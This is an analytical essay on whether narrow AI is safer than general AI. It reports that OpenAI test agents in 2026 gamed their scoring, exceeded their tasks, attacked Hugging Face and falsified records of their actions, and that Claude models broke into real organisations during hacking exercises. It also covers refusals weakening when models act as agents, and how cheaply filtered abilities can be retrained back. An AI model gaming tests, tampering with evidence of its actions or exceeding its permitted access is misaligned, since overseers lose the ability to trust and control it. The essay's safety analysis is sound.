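Unusual situations caused the worst trouble for Cruise, a driverless-taxi company that General Motors owned. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed under a Cruise car. The car then pulled over, which is sensible after most collisions, but this time it dragged the pedestrian 20 feet to the kerb. California's regulators later concluded that the company had not been fully truthful about the incident, and General Motors closed it in December 2024, according to Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026).

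Leaving the decision to a person doesn't prevent failure either. Many American hospitals used a program from the health-records company Epic that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was a tool in the strict sense, since it only raised alerts. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) checked the program against the records of a university hospital in Michigan and found that it had missed 67 per cent of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18 per cent of everyone admitted. Doctors who relied on it would have overlooked sick patients and wasted a great deal of time following up false alarms.

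Models like this can fail because patients, equipment and record-keeping differ between hospitals. A trial run can reveal the problem before anybody depends on the system. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a Google mammography system that did well on 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services. The researchers then ran it at 12 working sites without letting it affect anyone's care, and the new data differed enough that they had to reset the score at which it flags a case.

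A narrow system can do a lot of damage when it acts quickly and alone, as happened at the trading firm Knight Capital. On 1 August 2012, its order-handling software malfunctioned while processing 212 customer orders and sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The software used no machine learning and could only trade shares. This narrowness limited the kind of harm it could do, but not the amount. A cap on total orders or a person approving large trades would have helped much more.

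A system's safety from accidents seems to depend mostly on testing it where it is used and on limiting what it can do before someone notices a mistake. Narrowness helps with testing but is a poor substitute for it.

### What the agents did in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents. It had intended each one to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

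Many of these agents had received impossible tasks because of an error in the test, and they looked for some way to get a passing score anyway. The attack seems to have been aimed more at learning how the scoring worked than at stealing the answers. Agents joined in although they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. Some risked failing their own task to gather information for the group. Agents also researched ways to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained falsifications, all of them small.

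The investigators had only six days at OpenAI's offices and over a thousand very long transcripts to read, so they had AI agents do much of the reading, which they say were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. The exact figures may therefore be off, but the broad account doesn't depend on any single figure.

Anthropic had similar trouble on a smaller scale. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which it published in September 2026, describes four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and it ended up inside a real security company's database.

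Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. To test whether this belief explained its behaviour, researchers reran the model from points in the transcript with different evidence. Clearer signs that the targets were real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but didn't meaningfully change its actions unless the evidence was unambiguous, in which case it stopped. A second model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, but continued in most reruns, so the good outcome may have been luck. A third, Claude Opus 4.7, identified its target as a real company and assumed that the exercise allowed the attack.

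Anthropic attributes all this to biased reasoning and recklessness in pursuit of the task. It found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no coordination between agents and no attempt to conceal anything. This is Anthropic's judgement of its own product, and METR has agreed to investigate separately. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time and two newer models about 30 per cent. The newer models always first wrote that the setting appeared to be simulated, which it was, so it is hard to know what they would do on the real internet.

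Neither METR nor Anthropic reported an agent that people could no longer switch off, so these were not full losses of control. But the OpenAI case had several elements of one, including agents that knowingly exceeded their task and tampered with the evidence people would use to check on them.

### Would narrower systems have behaved better?

Every one of these agents had a narrow *assignment*, which was to break into a particular practice target. Giving a general agent one job clearly doesn't make it a narrow system. When the direct route failed, the agents drew on abilities that have little to do with hacking. They organised hundreds of workers, guessed how an examiner would read their answers, and opened accounts with outside services. A program that can only flag suspicious passages in software has no such abilities to fall back on. (Retraining a general model for one job may not remove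 them, which is a separate problem.)

Better containment would also have prevented much of this. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended, and a supporter of general agents could reasonably conclude that the remedy is better engineering. But containment failed at two leading AI companies, in exercises where they knew the agents were practising attacks, and a town council's IT department is unlikely to do better. A system that can't plan a break-in still can't do so after a configuration error, so narrowness protects people even when they make mistakes with other safeguards.

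Narrow software can escape its author's control. In November 1988 a graduate student released the Morris worm, a small program that copied itself from one computer to another. It spread much faster than he had expected and disrupted thousands of machines, and he could not recall it. The worm was about as narrow as software can be and had no real intelligence, but its author lost control because it could act and reproduce without him. However, it couldn't change its approach when people responded, and administrators cleaned it up within days.

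Narrowness should greatly reduce the risk of losing control, except when a system's narrow task is to attack or to spread. Public evidence from the past few years fits this, since the troubling incidents involve general agents and no similar ones are publicly known from mammography programs or driverless cars. But any buyer can also deny a model permission to act, which would have stopped the 2026 incidents without making the models less general.

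### Why counting incidents doesn't settle the matter

Driverless cars have been in hundreds of reported crashes, while Anthropic found four incidents involving hacking agents. These counts can't show which is more dangerous unless we also know how often each system had a chance to do harm.

Even for one company, the incident rate depends heavily on the denominator. Anthropic found its first three incidents among 141,006 test runs in which the model could have reached the internet, or about one in 47,000. It later searched roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found four, or one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, mainly because the wider search included so much activity unrelated to hacking. An office manager can't tell from either rate what to expect, because the 141,006 runs came from exercises in which the model had instructions to attack something and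 lacked the safeguards that customers get, while the wider collection includes many short, harmless tasks.

Miles are a much better unit than agent runs, because one mile of city driving is roughly like another and researchers can adjust for the differences. An agent's run might be a single question or, as in Anthropic's incidents, up to 34 hours of work, with each step depending on the ones before. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 262 papers on testing such systems and found only 14 that dealt mainly with how well their behaviour holds up over time.

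Reporting rules also distort the counts. Until 2025, American regulators required driverless-car companies to report very minor events as crashes, such as a car scraping its underside while turning into a car park. Human drivers don't report around half of their crashes. Only 22 per cent of the 736 public-road crashes that IIHS examined were serious enough that an ordinary driver would probably have told the police. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the other companies don't publish their mileage.

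How many agent incidents come to light depends largely on whether the developer looks for them. Anthropic's first search missed one of the four incidents. When a hospital model misses a patient, there may be no incident report, because on the ward it looks as if the patient got worse. Outsiders know how many sepsis cases Epic's program missed only because Wong and colleagues went back through the records. Some of the apparent difference in safety between narrow and general systems may therefore come from how closely people watch each.

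Severity is the hardest part of safety to measure, because people who worry about general agents mostly fear a rare disaster, and a clean record is weak evidence about rare events. If n comparable trials have produced no disaster, one can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the chance per trial is below about 3/n. Showing that it is below one in a million would take three million comparable trials. Taxi companies can collect that kind of evidence about crashes, but no one can collect it about a catastrophic loss of control, partly because agents change every few months. The case for narrow systems on this point therefore has to rest on what a system is able to do.

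### Misuse

Unlike most narrow systems, a general chat model can recognise a harmful request and refuse it. This defence against misuse weakens when the model acts as an agent.

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download, on the same harmful requests, first in ordinary chat and then with software they could operate and an instruction to carry out the request. Refusals fell for all eight, by between 15.5 and 84.4 percentage points. The largest drop was in Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, which refused 94 per cent of the requests in chat and 10 per cent as an agent. Telling a model that it was an agent, without giving it anything to operate, made little difference. But when the researchers made the software visible and still told the model to reply in words, Llama's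 refusals dropped to 40 per cent. The models' internal activity still registered that the requests were harmful, but they seem to have needed a stronger signal of harm to refuse.

Other experiments have found effects in the same direction. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) looked only at requests that a model had refused in chat, and found that 10 to 52 per cent of them, depending on the model, led to an unsafe action once the model could act. The model with the lowest figure hardly used the software, but every time it did so for a harmful request, the action was unsafe. Adding safety reminders to the instructions cut the rate of unsafe actions from 25 to 3 per cent for Google's Gemma 3, but only from 63 to 39 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen3.

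Those are fairly small models, and a government would more likely buy a leading one. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP* (not the similarly titled paper on the G7), tested six leading models of early 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. All six sometimes refused a request in words while carrying it out, and this happened 219 times even when the instructions stressed safety. Software that blocked forbidden actions reduced leaks of personal data, but the models attempted those actions just as often. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports the same weakening of refusals in models that read images, and finds that showing the model the original request again before its final answer partly corrects it.

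All of this evidence comes from mock-ups, and some newer models may do better. The experiments change a model's ability to act while keeping the model itself, and so its generality, the same. They are therefore good evidence for preferring tools to agents, but they don't support preferring narrow systems to general ones. The danger has also appeared outside experiments. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how spies used the company's model in their attacks.

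A narrow system is usually hard to misuse because it can't do what misuse would require. A mammography program, for example, can't help anyone plan a burglary. This protection disappears when the system's domain is itself dangerous.

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes an experiment at a small company that used a model to propose molecules for new medicines. Such models are normally set to avoid toxicity. For a conference on chemical weapons, the researchers set theirs to favor it instead, and in less than six hours the model proposed about 40,000 molecules that it scored as highly toxic, including a known nerve agent and many new compounds. The company made none of them, and predictions of toxicity can be wrong. Making a substance also takes skill, equipment and materials that software doesn't provide. Still, this was a narrow tool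 that did what its users set it to do and only produced suggestions for experts, and its owners got dangerous suggestions from it with very little effort.

Biology raises the same concern. Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, found that AI could redesign harmful proteins so that the screening software used by DNA suppliers missed many of them. The study was done entirely on computers. After its makers updated it, the screening software caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work. This is encouraging, but the update improved a checkpoint between a design and a physical product, and the design tools were no safer than before.

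A survey of 375 biological AI tools found that only 3 per cent had any safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2026), written by an international panel of experts. A protein model can't assess why someone wants a protein, so it can't refuse on those grounds as a chat model can. Developers can restrict access or leave dangerous material out of the training data, but academic groups often publish their models for anyone to download, for good scientific reasons.

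Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, argues that language models could let more people attempt a biological attack by explaining things that would otherwise take training, while biological design tools could increase the harm a skilled group can cause. If that's right, replacing general models with narrow design tools would reduce the first risk but increase the second. The two risks can also combine, since a general agent may be able to operate a design tool for someone who couldn't.

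A policy that sorts AI systems only by autonomy, generality and capability can't distinguish a model that proposes toxic molecules from AlphaFold, because both would get the same ratings. A funding agency that favoured narrow tools on those grounds alone would favour both. To tell them apart, the agency has to ask what a malicious expert could do with the output, and whether anything would stop them from using it in the physical world.

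## Can a general model be made narrow and kept that way?

A product that looks narrow may have a general model inside it. As Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark point out in *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025), developers who want AI for one field usually start with a general model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples from that field. A legal assistant made this way may refuse to answer questions about cooking, but its model learned about cooking and many other subjects before it was fine-tuned on contracts.

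The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), an earlier edition of the research agenda that classified AlphaFold and the robot lawnmower, distinguishes an AI model from an AI system. The model turns inputs into outputs, and the system combines the model with other parts, such as a user interface or a content filter. A seller can therefore truthfully call a system narrow even if the model inside it is general.

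One way to judge a narrowed general model is by how hard it would be to restore the missing abilities. Restoring them could take anything from rewording a question to weeks of retraining, depending on how the developer narrowed the model. A mammography program never had those abilities, so someone who wanted it to write fraudulent emails would have to train a language model, and owning the program wouldn't help.

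### Training on one domain from the start

The cleanest way to make a model narrow is to teach it only its task. This works for reading mammograms and playing chess, and a driverless car can learn to drive without training on a large collection of text. But some narrow skills may be very hard to learn without broader ones, and Michaud and colleagues built a puzzle that shows how this can happen.

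In the puzzle, a neural network is given 64 digits, each 0 or 1, and must determine whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd or even, without being told which positions count. Each of the four easy versions depends on its own 4 positions, and the hard version depends on all 16 together. A few extra digits indicate which version applies. A learner that tried sets of positions one by one would have about 635,000 to consider for an easy version and about 490 trillion for the hard one. On the hard version, a learner that has found 15 of the 16 positions still does no better than a coin toss.

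Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on the hard version alone, and none of them learned it within 2 billion examples. When the training also included the easy versions, 27 of 40 learned the hard one, typically within 200 million examples. These networks probably compute the parity (odd or even) of each group of four and then combine the four results.

The researchers call the puzzle "fairly contrived", and it is unclear how many real jobs resemble it. Reading mammograms apparently doesn't, but advising on planning applications might, since it requires ordinary language, some law and a good deal of knowledge about how people live. For work like that, vendors will probably offer a general model with some capabilities removed or blocked.

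### Filtering the training data

A developer can train a language model on nearly everything but leave out one dangerous subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several models from scratch, some on all the text and some on filtered text. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network).

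Their filter had two stages. A program first searched for documents that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. More than 90 per cent of documents didn't, and went straight into the training data. A small classifier, trained on examples that experts had labelled, then sorted the rest into documents to keep and documents to drop. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and dropped every document flagged by the word list, which was 8 to 10 per cent of the total.

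The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions on related but fairly harmless biology. A model could score 46 per cent by always picking the longest answer, compared with 25 per cent by guessing, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models did no better than chance on a harder version that didn't show them the options side by side. Filtering did not noticeably lower their scores on tests of general ability.

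O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by retraining the models on about 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The retraining ran for 10,000 steps, each a single adjustment of the parameters. The filtered models still resisted, whereas earlier safeguards had given way within several hundred steps at most, so filtering was more than ten times as durable.

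The attack's 10,000 steps took 17 hours on two Nvidia chips, which anybody can rent for that long for about $100. The researchers concede that an attacker who can manage 100 steps can almost certainly manage more. They expect finding good training material to be harder, since the project that assembled their collection had spent more than $200,000 on its data and tests. That would stop most amateurs but not a government, which could hire the experts anyway.

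An easier way around the filter is to give the model the missing information. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer to a question, it answered well, and an agent with a search engine can find such passages by itself. They reply that a person could use the same search engine, so the model adds little. That seems right for their test, because they had asked for questions that a non-expert could easily answer from the passage. It is less convincing for a paper that only a virologist can follow, because other readers would need the model to explain it.

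Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on behaviour. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, which can be removed, while a model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to help with crimes almost anywhere. If so, a health ministry could reasonably ask for a model that doesn't know how to make a virus more infectious, but it couldn't rely on filtering to make the model polite to patients.

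### Moonshot's attempt to remove hacking

Hacking is more a skill than a set of facts. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a general model with about 3 trillion parameters, and said it would publish the model's weights, the files that let anyone run and modify it, by 4 November. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at breaking into software during training. The company traced this to security material in the general training text and security exercises in the reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

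Moonshot also trained a version without these cuts, so their effect can be measured. In its test, a model received the code of real software with recently disclosed flaws, such as the Linux kernel, along with a short hint. It had three attempts to make the software run commands of its choosing. The uncut version succeeded on 90.5 per cent of the tasks, the released version on 81 per cent, and the previous model, Kimi K3, on 33.3 per cent (Constantin, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026). Removing the security material therefore eliminated only 9.5 points of a 57.2-point gain over K3.

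A more favourable description is that the failure rate doubled, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But an attacker can keep trying and needs only one flaw that works.

Moonshot wanted to avoid releasing a downloadable model that was better at hacking than anything already available, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). It never promised a model that couldn't hack, and it argues that open models help organisations find weaknesses in their own software. The cuts to the model's hacking ability may well have served Moonshot's purpose, but they didn't make the model narrow in any sense that would help a buyer.

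Filtering did much less here than in the biology experiment, perhaps partly because Moonshot started late. O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start of training, whereas Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with further training. K3 had already learned from a broad collection of text, so the cuts could only limit what the model learned afterwards.

Another likely reason is that hacking uses skills every good programmer needs, such as following how a program uses memory. Finding a flaw to repair it involves much of the same work as finding it to exploit it. Moonshot's comparison can't separate the two explanations. The second would be worse for buyers, because even early filtering couldn't remove hacking skills without making the model worse at programming.

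Developers usually also train models to refuse dangerous requests. But when American and British government testers asked K3 to develop attacks on software, its safeguards didn't stop it from trying, according to NIST, the US standards institute. K3 was limited more by its lack of skill. On average, it completed 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the most capable American models reached 28.5.

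### Removing abilities afterwards

Most models that an agency could buy have finished their main training, so developers also try to suppress abilities a model already has, which is called unlearning. In circuit breaking, one of the strongest methods, the developer trains the model to keep its internal activity unchanged on harmless text and to produce activity unrelated to the original on dangerous text, so that it can no longer use what it reads there. In ordinary tests this worked about as well as filtering. Unlike filtered models, models with circuit breaking also resisted answering when the answer was in the text they were given.

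However, unlearning doesn't last. The 2026 Singapore Consensus says the best methods withstand no more than several hundred steps of hostile retraining. The ability seems to remain in the model. Jain and colleagues, quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and that a little more training can revive what it hides.

Fine-tuning can remove safeguards even when nobody intends it to. When O'Brien and colleagues retrained their models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models still lacked the excluded knowledge. This matters for public bodies. A hospital, for example, may well want to fine-tune a model on its own documents. It could undo the safety work by accident, and its staff would have no particular reason to check.

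Filtering and circuit breaking together gave the best protection overall, but no combination worked when the researchers both retrained the model and showed it the relevant passage. They also tried to strengthen the filter by teaching models false biology, but this often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions.

### Keeping one skill and discarding the rest

Filtering and unlearning remove one subject from a general model, while distillation and pruning are attempts to keep one task and discard the rest. Distillation trains a small new network to imitate a large network's answers on the chosen task. Pruning deletes the parts of the large network that matter least to the task, then briefly retrains what remains.

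Michaud and colleagues compared pruning, distillation and training from scratch as ways to make models specialised for the programming language Python. They pruned a small Llama model from Meta. Pruning needed much less training data than the other two methods to reach a given quality at a given size. But once the network had retrained, deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting the least relevant ones. So there is probably no separate set of Python neurons that a developer could keep while deleting the rest.

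Pruning therefore seems to work well for shrinking a model, but it may not make the model narrow. In the odd-or-even puzzle, even after the researchers pruned networks as hard as they could while preserving one skill, a little retraining often brought back some of another. In this puzzle, training the network first with a penalty that pushes whole neurons toward zero kept the unwanted skill from coming back. The researchers didn't test what the pruned Python model could still do outside Python, a limitation they acknowledge.

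Distillation ought to be safer in this respect, because the new network starts blank and is trained only on data the developer chooses. O'Brien and colleagues report that Lee and colleagues distilled models on filtered data and found the missing abilities hard to restore. However, the largest model had only 500 million parameters, and the attempts to restore the abilities ran for at most 500 steps.

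Michaud and colleagues think the prospects for making a general model narrow depend on what it has learned. If the model is a huge collection of separate skills, a developer should in principle be able to copy out the ones that matter. If its competence comes from one general way of solving problems, any part worth keeping is also general, and a narrow copy will be weaker. Moonshot's result fits the second possibility a little better, at least for programming and hacking, but one result isn't enough to decide between them.

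### Limits outside the model

Vendors will offer many buyers something cruder. They will leave the general model unchanged, instruct it to discuss only a single subject such as parking permits, add a filter that blocks other subjects, and connect it to one database.

Instructions and filters tend to fail when people try hard to get around them. In one large competition, participants found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI products. If a model's weights are public, anyone can run it without the filter. Restrictions on access are more reliable because they don't depend on how the model interprets a request. A model that isn't connected to a payments system can't make a payment, however persuasive the user is.

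Access restrictions still depend on someone setting them up correctly, which is what went wrong when Claude models attacked real companies in 2026. Constantin mentions that Kimi K3 also escaped from a test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online.

These limits are also easy to remove, including by the vendor. A company that wants to sell more features can drop an instruction or add a connection in an overnight update, without retraining the model. The agency then has a broader system than the one it tested, possibly without signing anything new.

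### When narrow training has wide effects

Fine-tuning a model for one job can change how it behaves on other tasks. In an effect called emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with hidden security holes, starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the damage from narrow fine-tuning as broad but uneven, affecting answers to some test questions much more than others. They looked for a training schedule that taught the narrow task equally well with less harm elsewhere, but found no strong example. They also compared the model's internal activity before and after training. The change on the training examples overlapped considerably with the change on the test questions, which suggests that the training altered something the model uses for many purposes.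 The activity before fine-tuning helped to predict which answers would go wrong afterwards, so testers may eventually be able to tell in advance which questions to check.

This effect depends on the bad examples, so it doesn't imply that a model will turn malicious if a council fine-tunes it on sound planning decisions. But archives contain unsound decisions too, and an agency that trained a model on old case files, including years of unlawful refusals, would have more reason to worry. It isn't clear how bad the examples have to be or how many it takes. Someone should at least test a fine-tuned model outside its intended field, which is the test that a buyer of a "narrow" product would be most tempted to skip.

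### When a seller calls a product narrow

The 2026 Singapore Consensus treats autonomy, generality and capability as separate properties that a developer can limit. Confining a system to a closed environment limits its autonomy, and unlearning limits its generality. The third option, using a less capable model, deserves more attention than it gets. People often ask AI systems for simple things, such as a fact or a summary, and an office that sorts incoming letters doesn't need a model that can find flaws in the Linux kernel. A weak model has fewer dangerous abilities to remove. Some risk remains, because people can sometimes break a harmful project into requests that each look harmless.

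Overall, the contributors judge that developers have many methods for avoiding hazardous abilities, but that these are "not always reliable or competitive in practical applications". That seems about right, though it may slightly overrate unlearning.

A buyer who hears that a product is narrow should therefore ask what model is inside it and what that model learned before the vendor specialised it. If the vendor claims to have removed an ability, the buyer should also ask at what stage of training this happened, whether anyone has tried to restore the ability, and for how long. A vendor that only resells access to another company's model may not know, in which case it is safest to assume that the product still has every ability of the general model.

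For many purchases that is tolerable. A parking assistant that could still write poetry harms nobody. The council mainly needs to be sure that the assistant can't open tax records or send emails, and access restrictions that the council controls can prevent that fairly well. Whether the model actually lacks certain knowledge matters much more when the subject is weapons, or when a government pays for a model whose weights it intends to publish, because nobody can restrict access to the files or take them back once people have downloaded them.

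## Does being narrow make a system easier to verify?

Tests show how a system behaved only in the cases that somebody tried. Tegmark and Aguirre want stronger evidence, and the strongest kind is formal verification, a computer-checked mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, which is a precise statement of what it must and must not do. A program that controls one battery is a much better candidate for such a proof than a chat model that will discuss anything. This is mostly because the battery program's job is easy to specify, and general models can do jobs like that too.

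### What goes into a guarantee

A guarantee about something in the physical world requires a model of the surroundings, a specification, and a certificate. The certificate is evidence that the system will meet the specification as long as the surroundings behave like the model. Finding a certificate may take an enormous amount of computing, but checking one is usually quick, much as it is quicker to check a finished sudoku than to solve it. People keep the program that checks the certificate small because it has to be trustworthy, while the program that finds the certificate does not have to be.

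Take an electricity grid that should run at 50 hertz and must stay between 49.5 and 50.5. The frequency falls when demand exceeds supply and rises when supply exceeds demand. Every second, a controller reads the frequency and uses a large battery to cancel half of any deviation. Meanwhile, changes in demand and generation push the frequency up or down by at most 0.2 hertz. If the deviation is now x and the next push is w, the deviation a second later is:

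0.5x + w, where w is between −0.2 and 0.2

The specification is that the deviation never exceeds 0.5 hertz in either direction. The certificate is a slightly narrower range, from −0.4 to 0.4. A checker has to confirm that the grid starts inside this range, that the range lies within the limits, and that the grid can't leave the range in one second. The last condition holds because the largest deviation possible after one second is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2, which is exactly 0.4. The same reasoning applies to every later second, so the grid never leaves the range. These few lines of arithmetic cover every possible sequence of pushes, while testing can cover only some of them.

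But the proof applies only to the equation, which may not describe the grid accurately. Suppose the frequency is already 0.4 hertz low when a large power station fails and pushes it down by another 0.4. The battery cancels half of the first deviation, but the total still reaches 0.6. With this controller, the safe range has to be twice the largest push, so the guarantee is void if any push can exceed 0.25 hertz. The proof would still be correct, but it relies on a model that excludes pushes this large. Disturbances on real grids do sometimes exceed what was planned for. In August 2019, a gas power station and an offshore wind farm in Britain failed almost together after a lightning strike. The grid operator held enough reserve to cover the loss of one large source but not both, and about a million customers lost power.

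A specification can instead limit a probability, for example by requiring that the chance of leaving the safe range in a given year be below one in a thousand. The proof then depends on an estimate of how often large generators fail together.

An operator would probably want a cleverer controller than this one, perhaps a neural network that anticipates demand and spares the battery. Proving anything about the network itself might be hopeless. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a British research programme, Ammann describes a way round this that combines a main controller with a monitor and a simple backup. In the example, the monitor would accept any battery setting that brings the deviation within 0.2 hertz before the next push. It would replace any other setting with the one given by the rule that cancels half, which always passes. The guarantee then holds whatever the main controller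 does, so the proof would be the same for a narrow network or a general model.

### Britain's £59 million programme

Ammann's thesis belongs to Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that set out to fund this kind of guarantee on real infrastructure. The funder is the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Parliament created to support research that might lead to technological breakthroughs. ARIA published the programme's original thesis in early 2024. The programme aimed to show that the most advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped a successful demonstration would persuade people to use powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that checks what the AI proposes.

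ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for proposals published that April, explains how the gatekeeper would work. Experts in a field such as energy or transport would use AI assistants to help write a mathematical model of that field and a set of safety specifications. A much more capable AI system, too dangerous to use directly, would work in secure isolation to produce a controller for one task and a certificate that the controller met the specifications. If verification failed during operation, a more cautious backup would take over.

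The plan was therefore to use general AI to make narrow AI. ARIA intended to fine-tune copies of existing frontier models to build world models, reason consistently, verify safety and train controllers. It set aside £18 million for one non-profit organisation to do all of this, and another £1 million for up to five teams to share while they spent three and a half months writing full proposals. The project was partly meant to answer the familiar objection that, even if people could specify safety in the real world, AI that provably met the specification could not compete with AI that didn't.

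ARIA never made the £18 million award. The programme's director, David Dalrymple, explained why in ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025). Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he had expected, and METR's measurements had also exceeded expectations. He now thought that general models would soon acquire many of the needed abilities "by default", which made a dedicated team much less valuable. When he told colleagues that ARIA would probably choose none of the applicants, the agency's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", and the chief executive agreed.

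ARIA's decision rested on a forecast, and nobody funded the specialised team, so there is no result to compare with what the general models achieved. The decision therefore doesn't prove that public money can't compete with general AI. ARIA had also planned from the start to build on those models, so it gave up on fine-tuning them rather than on a rival kind of AI. The episode does suggest that skills added to a general model lose value quickly when the next general model is likely to have them anyway. A funder who wants lasting results should probably spend the money on something that the next model won't make obsolete.

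ARIA moved the £18 million into tools for verification. Ammann says AI agents now write software much faster than people can check it. The programme is therefore building open-source software that lets many agents write models, specifications and proofs while a small group of people directs and audits the work. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page on the programme's theory work lists 22 projects. Their main planned joint product is a dissertation-length definition of the languages for these models, specifications and proofs.

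The political aim also changed. Ammann thinks an international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than it had seemed, so the programme now tries to make society harder to attack, beginning with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's favoured first demonstration was a verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to communicate over dedicated wires, but many of these connections now use the internet, where attackers can reach them. In its latest funding call, on the current *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA asks teams to use AI to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks each finished system. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and it is too early to know how well the new plan works.

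Under the new plan, public money for verification is also likely to help make general models more capable, which is awkward for anyone who wants governments to steer away from general agents. AI companies need hard tasks to train on, and a proof checker can grade the answers and is much harder to cheat than ordinary software tests. Dalrymple expected the companies to use ARIA's open tools to improve their models' formal reasoning, and called this a win-win. He may be right, since better provers also make the tools more useful.

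### Checking a proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Dalrymple's forecast looked accurate a year later. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, a general model. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

The next day, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was the same statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independently written checkers then accepted the proof. The checkers ran on an exported copy that contained no executable code, so malicious instructions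 hidden in the original files could not have interfered.

Nobody had verified Claude itself, and other Claude models had broken into real companies' computers the same year. These facts had no bearing on whether the theorem was true, and neither did anyone's understanding of the proof. Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that an outside check of all 175,187 files found no errors. His own explanation for human readers was still a 265-page draft that reduced the hypothesis to thirteen assumptions in classical terms and had not yet proved any of them outright.

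Trust in the result depends entirely on the checker and the statement being checked, and weaknesses in both emerged in 2026. In July a researcher published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, and Lean's checker accepted it. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the proof exploited a programming error in the checker. A slightly outdated version of the main independent checker also accepted the proof, because of an unrelated error. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the formal report.

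Lean's official distribution now includes a checker that comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is consistent. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under close human supervision. The software that turns the checker into a running program could still have bugs, so there is also a version in a second programming language. Breitner (2026), who supervised the work, explains in *Riemann con leche* that it was a response to the worry that an agent might find it easier to exploit a bug in the checker than to prove a theorem. Breitner had not seen an agent try this unless asked to.

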